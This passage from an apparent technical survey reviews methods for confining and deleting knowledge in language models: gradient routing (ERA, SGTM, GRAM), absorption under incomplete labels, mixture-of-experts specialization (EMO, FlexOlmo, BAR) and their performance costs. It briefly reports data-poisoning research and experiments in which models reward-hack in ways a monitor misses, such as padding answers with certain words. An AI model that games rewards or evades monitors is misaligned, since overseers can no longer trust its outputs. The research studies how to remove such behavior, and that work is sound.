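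On a whole subject like virology, NULLs probably have the same weakness as memorization sinks, since every virology paper updates the shared neurons. Roland and colleagues think this could be an important difference from GRAM, which can limit how often specialist text changes the core. The Harry Potter result doesn't show whether NULLs would work on virology, because the names and events in the books rarely appear in ordinary web text, whereas much of virology also appears in general biology. Ghosal and colleagues tested no model larger than 1 billion parameters. A removal request also has to match a source that the developer defined before training.

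## Absorption and training with incomplete labels

A developer who can label unwanted data accurately could use the labels to remove it from the training set. The main advantage of routing the data instead is that one training run produces several versions of a model. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has another advantage when the labels miss some of the unwanted data. The network seems to learn much of the missed material in the reserved part anyway, so deleting that part removes it too. They call this absorption.

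Shilov and colleagues expect missed documents to matter more as models grow. They cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant across model sizes. A filter that misses a fixed share of documents lets more through as the dataset grows, so it would have to become more accurate to give the same protection. But that research concerned text crafted to influence a model's behavior, and learning a whole subject may take far more text.

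### How absorption might work

Cloud and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features then help the model predict related examples that nobody routed, which makes the errors on those examples smaller.
3. Because the errors are smaller, the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features.

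The unlabeled examples may also strengthen the features that are already in the region.

A model with two weights illustrates this. Its output is (a + b)x, where b is the reserved weight and a stands for the rest of the network. The input x and the correct output are both 1, and both weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5, so each step moves every unfrozen weight by half the current error.

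| Training step | Error before the step | a afterwards | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled example, only b can change | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labeled example, only b can change | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabeled example, both can change | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The output is now exactly 1, so further unlabeled examples would change nothing. Deleting b leaves an output of 0.125.

Suppose b is switched off on unlabeled examples. The error on the third example is then 1 instead of 0.25, and a moves by 0.5, four times as far. The next unlabeled example moves a to 0.75, and later ones bring it closer to 1. Deleting b would then remove almost nothing, because a has learned the whole task. A filtered network that trains on the missed examples learns the task in the same way, since it has no reserved weight to reduce the error.

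The order of the examples also matters. If the unlabeled example came first, a and b would each move by 0.5, and deletion would leave half of the capability behind. The reserved part has to start learning the capability before the rest of the network does, which in a real training run presumably depends on how many labeled examples appear near the start.

### Children's stories with some labels missing

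Cloud and colleagues tested this with the children's stories, in which the forget set (stories that mention trees or forests) made up 20% of the data. They labeled only a fraction of the forget stories and treated the others as retain stories. At every fraction below 100%, Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA) raised the forget loss more than filtering did, both immediately after deletion and after retraining on 64 forget stories. But ERA also led to a higher loss on retain stories, and this loss grew as they routed more data.

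They also tried a version of DEMix with two MLPs in each layer, one for retain stories and one for forget stories, with only one active at a time. Unless every forget story was labeled, deleting the forget MLP made the model *better* at forget stories. The retain MLP had learned from the unlabeled forget stories while the forget MLP was switched off, as in the second version of the two-weight model. But the retain MLP had also trained on far more text, so it might have been the better of the two anyway. DEMix's failure is consistent with absorption needing a shared forward pass, but the experiment doesn't show that this was the cause.

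ERA doesn't isolate the effect of absorption either. Its gradient weight of −0.75 trains the original neurons away from predicting "tree" in labeled stories, while unlabeled stories train them toward it at full strength. If every "tree" token had an equally strong effect, the negative updates would outweigh the positive ones once more than about 57% of the forget stories were labeled. Some of ERA's lead over filtering may therefore come from labeled stories reversing what the model learned from unlabeled ones. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) has no negative weights, so its results are easier to interpret.

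### Leakage at different model sizes

Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish stories left unlabeled in their bilingual dataset. The loss on Spanish of the model trained on filtered data dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few stories. The loss fell more slowly with SGTM and with the earlier method of Cloud and colleagues, and SGTM had the highest Spanish loss of the three at every unlabeled share above zero.

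In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. That 40% is about 287 million tokens, so 2% leakage means the remaining network learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 5.7 million tokens.

Leakage also fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the reserved part stayed at one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per block. Those 64 neurons are an eighth of the MLP neurons in each block of the smallest model and about 3% in the largest. But Shilov and colleagues increased the training data along with model size, so the larger models were trained on more labeled Spanish. The trend might come from the extra labeled text, the extra parameters or both.

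Shilov and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept, and extrapolating from them to the largest language models would be a big jump. Spanish also made up most of the training text, so the reserved part had plenty of labeled examples from the start. Even biology, at nearly 4% of their Wikipedia data, is probably more common than a hazardous subject would be.

### Half the labels missing

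Roland and colleagues tested rarer subjects with their four specialist fields, each of which made up only 0.25% of the training text. They trained models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from half of the data. In gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), unlabeled text passes through and updates the core and all four modules. Filtering and LoRA treat unlabeled text as general text.

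With every module off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the forgotten fields, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. At this model size each field had about 20 million tokens, so the filtered model trained on roughly 10 million unlabeled tokens per field. Some of its 0.85 comes from the little it learned about each field from general text, but filtering works poorly when it misses half of the data it is meant to remove.

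LoRA's result matches the two-weight model's prediction. The base model trains on the unlabeled specialist text before any adapter exists, so the shared weights have to learn it. LoRA matched GRAM in most respects when labels were accurate, so performance with missing labels is the clearest reason so far to prefer GRAM.

Roland and colleagues had to change the architecture to get good performance, reducing each module from 10% of the baseline's MLP size to 1.25% and the core MLP to 95%. The score of 0.60 was measured before any relearning test, so part of the gap could be suppression that fine-tuning would reverse.

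They also evaluated only the configuration with all four modules off. Unlabeled virology text updates the cybersecurity module as well as the virology one, and no rule directs it to the virology module. Absorption might direct it there, but we don't know whether a developer could turn on virology alone without bringing back some cybersecurity capability. Roland and colleagues propose that absorption explains GRAM's lead, but say that nobody has tested this directly in their setting.

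### Do the updates go to the reserved part?

In the two-weight model, a and b receive identical updates from the unlabeled example, and absorption works only because b has made the error small. In a real network, the reserved part might also receive a larger share of each update. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is the neuron's activation times the output error. If a Spanish word produces an activation of 0.9 in a reserved neuron and 0.1 in an ordinary one, the reserved neuron's outgoing weight gets a gradient nine times as large. The reserved neuron then learns more Spanish, which could widen the gap between the two.

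Shilov and colleagues looked for this kind of self-reinforcement in an SGTM model trained with perfect labels. They ran test stories in both languages through the model without masking. For each story, they measured the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient, separately for the reserved and ordinary weights, and divided each norm by the size of the corresponding weights.

Spanish stories updated the reserved weights much more strongly than English stories did. Spanish stories also updated the reserved weights more than the ordinary weights, while English stories updated the ordinary weights more. Shilov and colleagues take this as confirmation of absorption.

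The explanation fits the ordinary weights less well. They received updates of similar size from both languages, with the English updates only slightly larger. If update size alone determined what they learned, they should have learned a fair amount of Spanish, which is hard to reconcile with the very low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but leave the question to future work. Their suggestion is plausible, because updates that point in different directions on different stories would largely cancel out over training.

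The measurement also describes a finished model, after the reserved part has specialized, so it can't show how the specialization began or what happened to unlabeled Spanish early in training. A more direct test of the three steps would be to compare how strongly the same unlabeled stories pull the ordinary weights toward Spanish with the reserved part switched on and off.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing to confine reward hacking to a removable adapter. In exploratory experiments with small models, gradient norms did not differ strongly between that adapter and the one they kept.

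Ward and colleagues also distinguish two effects that Cloud and colleagues grouped together. They use "absorption" only when the removable part takes a larger share of each update, and "inoculation" when it reduces the error and so shrinks every update. By these definitions, the two-weight model shows inoculation.

To test whether inoculation was enough to explain the results, Ward and colleagues compared routing with a method that first trains the removable adapter on labeled examples only, then freezes it while the other adapter learns. Routing did better, which suggests that a fixed adapter's effect on the errors isn't the full explanation. However, the comparison used one training run per method, and they describe their evidence for both effects as limited, so the partial-label results are better supported than the explanation for them.

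### Harmless text with the wrong label

Classifiers also flag harmless text by mistake. Cloud and colleagues note that automated toxicity filters can exclude valuable writing by marginalized groups. With filtering, the model never learns from wrongly flagged text. SGTM trains on this text but directs what the model learns from it to the reserved part, so deleting that part removes what was learned.

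Shilov and colleagues tested both kinds of error together on the English and Spanish stories. They varied the true positive rate (the share of Spanish that the classifier flags) and the false positive rate (the share of English that it flags), and trained SGTM and filtered models at each combination. Ten percent of the English text was always correctly labeled as retain data.

SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering across most of the range. The gap was widest when the classifier was accurate and narrowed as the classifier got worse. One likely reason for the narrowing is that filtering removes more English text as false positives rise.

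SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering did in nearly every setting where the classifier missed some of the Spanish text. Its lead was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of that text. Filtering could match SGTM only when the classifier caught all of it.

Absorption could change how a developer sets up a classifier, which usually scores each document and flags those above a threshold the developer picks. A low threshold catches more hazardous text but also flags more harmless text, as the hazardous-biology classifier did. With filtering, a developer may have to accept losing some harmless text to avoid missing hazardous documents. If absorption compensates for most of the missed documents, the developer could choose a higher threshold and keep more of the harmless biology. The experiment supports this only for Spanish, with errors that the researchers introduced at random.

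### Labels that are missing for a reason

Random labeling errors are probably the easiest case for absorption. When a random 40% of Spanish stories have no label, they look just like the other 60%, so features that the reserved part learned from the labeled stories apply directly to the unlabeled ones. But real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous procedure described in everyday words or a paper from a neighboring field.

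Adding a second input to the two-weight model shows the problem. The new input has its own ordinary weight and reserved weight, both starting at zero. If the labeled examples use only the first input and an unlabeled example uses only the second, what the reserved part has learned doesn't reduce the error on the unlabeled example. That error is 1, and the second ordinary weight moves by 0.5, the same amount as if the reserved part had been off. Absorption can help only to the extent that labeled and unlabeled examples share features.

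Some tests go beyond random labeling errors. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unlabeled biology was whatever appeared in articles on other topics, and SGTM still left less biology knowledge in the model than either filter did. This is encouraging, although a paragraph about cells in a medical article uses much the same vocabulary as a biology article. Cloud and colleagues' 20 virology words also covered only part of a subject, but effects other than absorption might have contributed to that result, as they might have in the experiment with tree stories.

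Ward and colleagues designed their method to handle systematic labeling errors. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, the labels come from an automatic monitor that always misses certain forms of cheating. In one small environment, it flags a model for padding its answers with "actually", "exactly" or "quite" to earn extra reward, but never for using "indeed". Across six such environments, catching some forms of cheating was enough to suppress the forms that the monitor missed.

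In a larger experiment, though, the model came to cheat mostly in one way that the monitor could detect, so there were few unlabeled examples to absorb. Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned from a fixed dataset in which they had labeled a random 20% of the cheating examples. They also warn that the method can fail when what the removable part learns from detected cheating doesn't generalize to undetected cheating. None of these monitors was a language model, though a developer would probably use one in practice.

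Mislabeling a hazardous document as harmless could be worse than leaving it unlabeled. SGTM switches the reserved part off when it trains on text labeled as harmless, so the ordinary weights would learn from the full error on that document, as a did when b was off. The Spanish experiments did not test this case, because every missed story went into the unlabeled group. A developer could reduce the risk by labeling only a small amount of very safe text as harmless and leaving everything doubtful unlabeled.

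## Specialization in mixture-of-experts models

In the methods described so far, the developer decides which part of the network learns from which text. In a standard mixture of experts, the router in each layer learns which experts should process each token. If experts came to specialize by subject, a developer could find the virology expert after an ordinary training run and delete it. Confining knowledge this way would take very little extra work, because mixtures of experts are now a standard design for large language models.

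### How the router picks experts

The router is a matrix with one row for each expert. When a token arrives with the internal vector x, the router multiplies x by expert i's row, rᵢ, to get a score sᵢ = rᵢ · x. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all experts j

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs:

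y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the output is 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x). Some designs rescale the two weights to add up to 1, and some add a shared expert that runs on every token.

Experts 3 and 4 do not process this token, so their weights get no gradient from it. Top-k routing is therefore a form of gradient routing in which a learned score replaces the developer's label. If the developer deletes expert 1, the router selects the expert with the next-highest score, and the token goes to experts 2 and 3.

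Left unconstrained, routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others undertrained. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss. A common version is n Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With two experts and k = 1, an even split gives 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to the first expert, with an average probability of 0.9, the loss is 1.8. Training pipelines often compute this loss over only a few documents at a time, which pushes the router to spread even a single document across many experts.

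### What the experts specialize in

Mistral's 2024 report on its Mixtral model compared how tokens from different domains were distributed among the experts, according to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026). In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick say the report found little specialization, and they think this is probably because Mixtral's experts started as copies of one trained network. Another 2024 report, on the OpenMoE models, found that experts specialized by token, and that the surrounding text hardly affected which expert was chosen. But reports on other models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OLMoE, found that texts from different domains used markedly different experts.

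Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested the OpenMoE claim on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by placing the word "apple" in an everyday text and in one about coding. The router chose mostly the same experts for both in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE's result came from too little training.

One explanation for specialization is that the router only multiplies each token's internal vector by a matrix R. The scores of two tokens with vectors x₁ and x₂ differ by R(x₁ − x₂), so tokens with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical scores and go to the same experts. Five pretrained models showed this pattern, both for single tokens and for whole passages. Tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same expert. Experts therefore group text by any features its vectors share, including but not limited to subject matter.

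Other results in the same paper suggest that a subject's experts may be hard to identify. When different models answered the same question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In the deeper layers, prompts on unrelated subjects could activate almost identical experts while the model processed them, and the experts that stayed idle still mattered once the model began generating text. A developer who deleted only the experts that activate while the model processes virology questions might miss some that help generate the answers.

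In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how varied each expert's subjects are in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an internal vector into many features that each tend to stand for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, had a description written for each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert that handled a single subject should all fall into one cluster, while a random assortment of 20 features would cover about 16.6. On average, an expert's features covered 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

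An expert devoted to medicine could score above 1, because with 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases might well fall into separate ones. Still, a score of 11 is closer to random than to a single subject. Lasy and colleagues also found that each expert received text from the different parts of a large text collection in roughly the same proportions as in the whole collection.

Experts might mix subjects for two reasons. First, unrelated features seldom appear together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other, whereas closely related features would interfere. Second, when a batch contains few subjects, the load-balancing loss forces the router to divide each subject among many experts.

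If this is right, deleting one expert from a standard model would remove some knowledge of many topics but leave most of the model's knowledge of a subject such as virology intact in other experts. A developer who wants experts that match subjects would have to change the training.

### One pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, made that change without labeling any subjects. They assume that the tokens in one document mostly share a subject, so the only information they need is where each document begins and ends. For every document, each layer does the following:

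1. The router computes probabilities for every token, as usual.
2. It averages them over the document, and the d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
3. For each token, it sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1.
4. Each token goes to its top k experts within the pool.

If the earlier token, with probabilities 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, is in a document with one other token, whose probabilities are 0.04, 0.06, 0.60 and 0.30, the averages are 0.34, 0.15, 0.345 and 0.165. A pool of three therefore contains experts 1, 3 and 4. The first token would have used experts 1 and 2, but now uses 1 and 3, with weights of about 0.84 and 0.12. Expert 2 learns nothing from this document.

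A model trained with pools of 32 experts worked well with 32 experts and worse with any other number, so the researchers drew a new pool size at random for each document. They also computed the load-balancing loss over many more documents at once. Balancing over only a few documents had made training unstable, because it spreads each document's tokens across many experts and so works against the pools.

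The main EMO model has 128 experts in each layer, one of them shared, and activates 8 for each token. About 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active at a time, and it trained on 1 trillion tokens. With every expert available, it performed about as well as a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture and training data. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing gives 25%, and the standard model scored 42.4%. On the other four sets of benchmarks, EMO was 0.8 to 1.9 points worse.

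The main test was how well the model works with only a few of its experts. For each of 16 subject groups in MMLU, Wang, Bhagia and Min ranked the experts by their average probability on sample questions from that group, kept the highest-ranked ones in each layer and discarded the rest. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. The last column is for a model that was trained as a standard mixture of experts and used document pools only for a final 50 billion tokens.

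| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pools only at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The standard model lost about 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 with 16, which on MMLU would leave it close to guessing. A more elaborate method of choosing the experts did not prevent these losses. With 8 experts, the standard model answered a question about hours of sleep by repeating "2005", while EMO's 8-expert subset got it right. Looking for the right parts after training worked badly when training had not put anything in particular there, as with the search techniques that failed to find facts in GPT-J.

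EMO also performed about as well on grade-school math problems with 16 experts (12.2% correct) as with all of them (12.0%). This is weak evidence that the subset preserves math ability, because the full model's accuracy was already low.

The researchers then compared EMO's subsets with models of the same size trained from scratch, using smaller runs of 130 billion tokens. A 32-expert subset at least matched a standard mixture with 32 experts, and an 8-expert subset at least matched a dense model of the same size. But the subsets did worse than the models trained from scratch on MMLU's catch-all "other" category, which the researchers left out of their averages. They take this failure as a sign that capabilities sit in separate groups of experts, since a general task would then need more groups than a small subset contains. That is plausible, but a small subset might also lack breadth for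 other reasons.

Their analysis of routing supports this. They clustered tokens by the experts that processed them. In the standard model, the clusters were kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while in EMO they were subjects, such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. The researchers also measured how similar expert use was between pairs of 24 kinds of web text. Similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs in the standard model and generally below 0.4 in EMO's later layers. The early layers showed little structure by subject in either model.

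### Experts trained by separate data owners

EMO lets the router learn the groups, while *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) fixes them according to who owns the data. It is designed for organizations, such as hospitals or banks, that have useful text but can't share it.

Every data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. Each owner builds a two-expert version in which both experts begin as copies of the public model's MLPs. The owner then trains one expert on their own data and keeps the other expert and the attention layers frozen. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen one, the new experts also work tolerably well with each other. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the frozen one, the average benchmark score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to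 38.8.

The router needs no joint training either. Each owner contributes one row of its weights, which starts as the average embedding of the owner's documents and is then trained along with the expert. The developer stacks these rows to combine the experts. During training, each private expert competes only with the public one, so the combined router subtracts a small amount from every private expert's score to keep it from being chosen too often.

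The final model has eight experts, one public and seven for simulated private datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit. Four experts are active for each token. The model's average score was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The math score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2. A four-expert version scored 47.8, slightly above the 46.3 of a mixture trained on all the data together with the same compute, but below the 51.5 of one trained with twice as much.

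Shi and colleagues also removed the news expert, which made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. The private data trained only one expert and one row of the router, so removing both guarantees that the remaining experts hold nothing learned from that data. GRAM and selective gradient masking can't give this guarantee.

The guarantee covers only a dataset, though, and a model can learn the same capability from other data. The developers had used a classifier to keep news articles out of the public model's training text, but that model still scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the complete model. The public model already had most of the ability, so deleting the news expert couldn't remove it. A developer who wanted to use this design for virology would first have to filter virology out of the public text. The public model would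 learn normally from any documents the filter missed, as the base model does under a LoRA adapter.

Sharing an expert's weights also reveals a little of its training data. The researchers gave the model a 32-token passage from each of 10,000 math documents and generated ten continuations of each passage. With the math expert included, the model closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them.

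### Adding skills to a finished assistant

FlexOlmo's experts learn from pretraining text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), the experts also go through post-training. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that has already been post-trained.

The starting model's MLPs become a frozen "anchor" expert. For each new skill, the developer pairs the anchor with a new expert and trains each pair separately. Full training has three stages: mid-training, which continues pretraining on 50 billion tokens from the field; supervised fine-tuning on example answers; and reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems and assigns the reward. The math and code experts went through all three stages. The experts for tool use (calling outside software) and safety had only supervised fine-tuning.

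FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the new expert didn't work for BAR's fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. With the embeddings and output layer frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use, hardly better than with no training, because it couldn't learn the special tokens for calling a function. When those layers were trained too, it scored 46.4. During reinforcement learning, the math expert's reward stayed flat until the attention layers were also trained. BAR therefore freezes the shared layers during mid-training, unfreezes the embeddings and output layer for fine-tuning, and unfreezes everything except the anchor for reinforcement learning.

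The shared layers now differ slightly between pairs, and BAR averages them to combine the experts. Finally, it trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning examples.

Morrison and colleagues compared the result with retraining a single model on all the new data, using either post-training alone or both mid-training and post-training.

| Category | Starting model | BAR | Retrained, without mid-training | Retrained, with mid-training |
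|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 23.6 | 56.2 | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 49.9 | 43.6 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| Average, including safety | 31.3 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

BAR performs about as well as full retraining on the added skills, except in code. General knowledge and reasoning did not change. The chat score, which combines open-ended conversation with following precise instructions, fell by 10 points, twice as much as under retraining without mid-training. The paper's claim that BAR causes no degradation in existing domains holds for the skills added one after another, but not for chat.

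Merging the experts probably isn't the main cause of the weak chat performance, because each of the four, paired with the anchor, already scored between 38 and 43 on chat before the merge. The scores would have been much lower if the researchers had not mixed general examples into every expert's fine-tuning data, since a math expert fine-tuned on math alone scored 15.7. The anchor's weights were unchanged in all these cases.

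When the researchers replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 2 points. Replacing a math expert that had been trained without reinforcement learning raised the math score from 43.2 to 56.2. To replace an expert, the developer has to train the new one, average the shared layers again and retrain the router. The other experts keep their weights, but the shared layers change a little, so the experts are not completely separate. Upgrading the anchor requires retraining every expert.

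BAR also runs all five experts on every token. With only four active, the average score fell slightly, to 48.2. With three, the math score fell to 19.5, below the starting model's.

### A sufficient subset can leave copies elsewhere

If 32 experts can handle biology by themselves, a user can save memory by loading only those. Deleting them removes biology from the model only if the other 96 experts cannot handle it.

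Suppose a subject consists of 100 facts and two models have four experts each. In both models, experts 1 and 2 together store all 100 facts. Experts 3 and 4 store none of the facts in the first model and 80 in the second. Both models get a perfect score when only experts 1 and 2 are kept, so that test can't distinguish them. Deleting experts 1 and 2 reveals the difference, because it leaves no facts in the first model and 80 in the second.

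EMO's results are all of the first kind. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a developer could switch off the experts for gambling or biomedicine in some applications, but they list this as future work. Removing a capability this way would require that the remaining experts hadn't learned the same material. The document pools reward a small group of experts for handling a document well, but no part of the loss penalizes other experts for learning the material too. If pool size is drawn evenly between 8 and 127, the average is about 68, so a typical biology document can train experts from a pool that covers about half the layer. The differences in expert use between subjects suggest that deleting experts would have some effect, but they don't show how large it would be.

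BAR comes closer to confining a skill to one expert. Adding the tool-use expert raised the combined model's tool-use score from 19.9 to 45.8. This shows that adding the expert improved the skill, but not that deleting the expert would remove it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also changed the shared layers, which were averaged in the combined model and would remain after a deletion. The experiments add and replace experts but don't delete one from the finished model.

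To test whether experts were redundant, the DeepSeek developers removed the top experts in their own models and measured the drop in performance, as *MoE Routing Testbed* and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick both mention. A large drop shows that the experts are not redundant, but not whether they specialize by subject. Among the designs with an expert per subject, DEMix and FlexOlmo both passed a removal test, and GRAM passed a harder one that added fine-tuning on the removed subject.

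Several studies of standard models found a small group of experts that handles most tokens in every domain, according to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick. If EMO has such a group, ranking experts by how much biology uses them would put it near the top. A small biology model should keep those experts, but deleting them from the full model would damage everything else. To run the test on EMO, a developer would therefore have to find experts that biology uses much more than other subjects do, delete those, and compare the result with a model that never trained on biology.

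## What confinement costs in performance and compute

Even when confinement works, it reduces the model's performance. Text that updates only a reserved part of the network doesn't train the rest, which must work without that part once it is removed. The table shows the effect on text the models were meant to stay good at.

| Method and model size | What the researchers removed | Result on general text | Filtering in the same test |
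|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, 0.7 billion parameters | Virology | Loss 0.03 higher after repair and retraining | Not tested |
| SGTM, 254 million | Wikipedia biology | Compute penalty of 5% or 6% | Gain of 10% or 15% |
| GRAM, 26 million | 4 story topics | Compute ratio of 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GRAM, 26 million | 4 to 20 story topics, always 20% of the text | About 0.88 | Not tested |
| GRAM, 800 million | 4 specialist fields, 1% as much text as the general data | Roughly equal to filtering | 0.99 |

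The units differ, so the rows don't rank the methods, but the causes are similar.

### Where general performance goes

When Cloud and colleagues used ERA, loss on retain stories rose in proportion to the amount of data they routed. In quick checks on their image classifier, they traced the lost accuracy to the routing rather than the extra penalty on activations. They suspect that routing many concepts to separate regions would leave a model with a high training loss.

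The repair after deletion takes little compute by comparison, using about 0.03% of the training text in the 0.7-billion-parameter model. After the repair, the loss is still 0.03 higher than it was before deletion. That figure leaves out any harm that routing did during training, and the paper includes no ordinary model of the same size that would reveal it.

The SGTM paper reports its compute penalty on general knowledge as 5% in two places and 6% in two others, for the same measurement. Shilov and colleagues don't explain the difference, but rounding could account for it. If the ordinary model needs 5.3% less compute than SGTM, then SGTM needs 5.6% more than the ordinary model, and these round to 5% and 6%. The paper also describes the 6% as the compute used by the masking operations, which is misleading because Shilov and colleagues calculate the penalty from the final loss and never time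 those operations. The penalty means that the model learned less from the same amount of training.

The fitted curve scales model size and training text together, so a 5% penalty is equivalent to training an ordinary model that is about 2.5% smaller on about 2.5% less text.

Part of the cause is probably that the biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, update only weights that the developer later deletes. The filtered models avoided this waste by training on other articles instead, and they beat the unfiltered model on general knowledge, by 10% with the weak filter and 15% with the strict one. SGTM is about 14% behind the weak filter in compute, and this figure is more relevant than the 5% to a developer choosing between the two.

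GRAM's results also depend on how much of the training text leaves the core unchanged. In the first story experiment, the four topics made up about 8% of the text if all 48 topics were of similar size. Auxiliary spread was 0.3, so 70% of the specialist batches, or roughly 6% of all batches, did not update the core. When Roland and colleagues varied the number of topics, they fixed specialist text at 20%, which raises the share of all batches that did not update the core to 14%. The core's compute ratio was then about 0.88 whether there were 4 topics or 20. They call this near the baseline, which understates a loss equivalent to 12% of the compute.

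At 800 million parameters, fewer than 2% of batches bypassed the core, even after the extra sampling of specialist text, and the performance loss nearly vanished. Text on dangerous subjects is usually rare too, so this result is encouraging. This model also had more room, because it kept a full-size core and added the modules on top. In the story experiments, the core MLP had 1,856 hidden neurons, compared with the baseline's 2,048.

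Differences of a few points need caution. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.96 on general text and partly labeled filtering scored 0.99, but filtering with perfect labels scored only 0.92. Roland and colleagues attribute the differences to transfer from the specialist text. That text was only about 1% of the data, so transfer would have to be remarkably strong to explain them fully.

How batches are composed can affect performance as much as the modules do. In the test with 200 million parameters, GRAM's general score was 0.94 when each batch had a single label and 0.99 when batches mixed labels. The ordinary model scored 0.95 and 1.00 under the same conditions, so the modules lowered the score by about 0.01.

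### Extra parameters, fewer training runs

The four GRAM modules in the 800-million-parameter model increase its MLP parameters by 40% and its total parameters by about a quarter. With one module on, the model does about 6% more computation per token. SGTM adds no parameters because it reserves weights the model already has, but deleting them leaves a slightly smaller network.

To account for GRAM's extra parameters, Roland and colleagues shorten its training until its estimated compute (tokens multiplied by active parameters) equals the baseline's. By a rough calculation, this removes only about 1.4% of the training text at the 800-million settings, because a module is active on fewer than a quarter of the batches.

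In return, the developer trains and stores one model instead of the five that filtering needs. A single model is also easier to serve when few customers want the virology version, since a dedicated copy would sit idle much of the time.

The saving depends on how much text the versions share. All five filtered models in that comparison train on nearly the same 16 billion tokens, so combining them saves almost four runs. In the bilingual experiment of Shilov and colleagues, most of the data was Spanish, so SGTM saves only 28%. An SGTM run covers 1,184 million tokens, while training one model on both languages and another on English alone would take 1,650 million. A developer who needs only the English model would train on 466 million tokens with filtering and get a better model. LoRA adapters on a filtered base also take only one run's compute, so the fivefold saving favors GRAM over separate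 filtered models but not over LoRA adapters.

### Skill against isolation

GRAM's auxiliary spread shows the trade-off most directly. These are the compute ratios on the stories at the two extremes:

| Specialist batches that update the core | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

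Letting the gradient reach the core improves performance on all topics, including those the developer wants to remove. Forgotten topics gained slightly more than retained ones, so the gap between them after relearning shrank from 0.10 to 0.07. A story about aliens teaches the core both how stories are built and what aliens do in them, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. Blocking the gradient helps keep knowledge of aliens out of the core, but the core then also learns nothing about storytelling from that story.

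Raising core robustness, the chance that a module is active on general text, has the opposite effect. Increasing it from 0 to 1 lowered the score on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92, because the modules specialized less. The score on forgotten topics after relearning also fell, from 0.90 to 0.83. Roland and colleagues recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a robustness of 0.2 to 0.5.

LoRA has no equivalent of the spread setting, so the developer can only adjust how training compute is split between the base and the adapters. Shifting compute toward the base raised the general score from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered the retained score from 1.06 to 0.90, while scores on the forgotten topics hardly changed.

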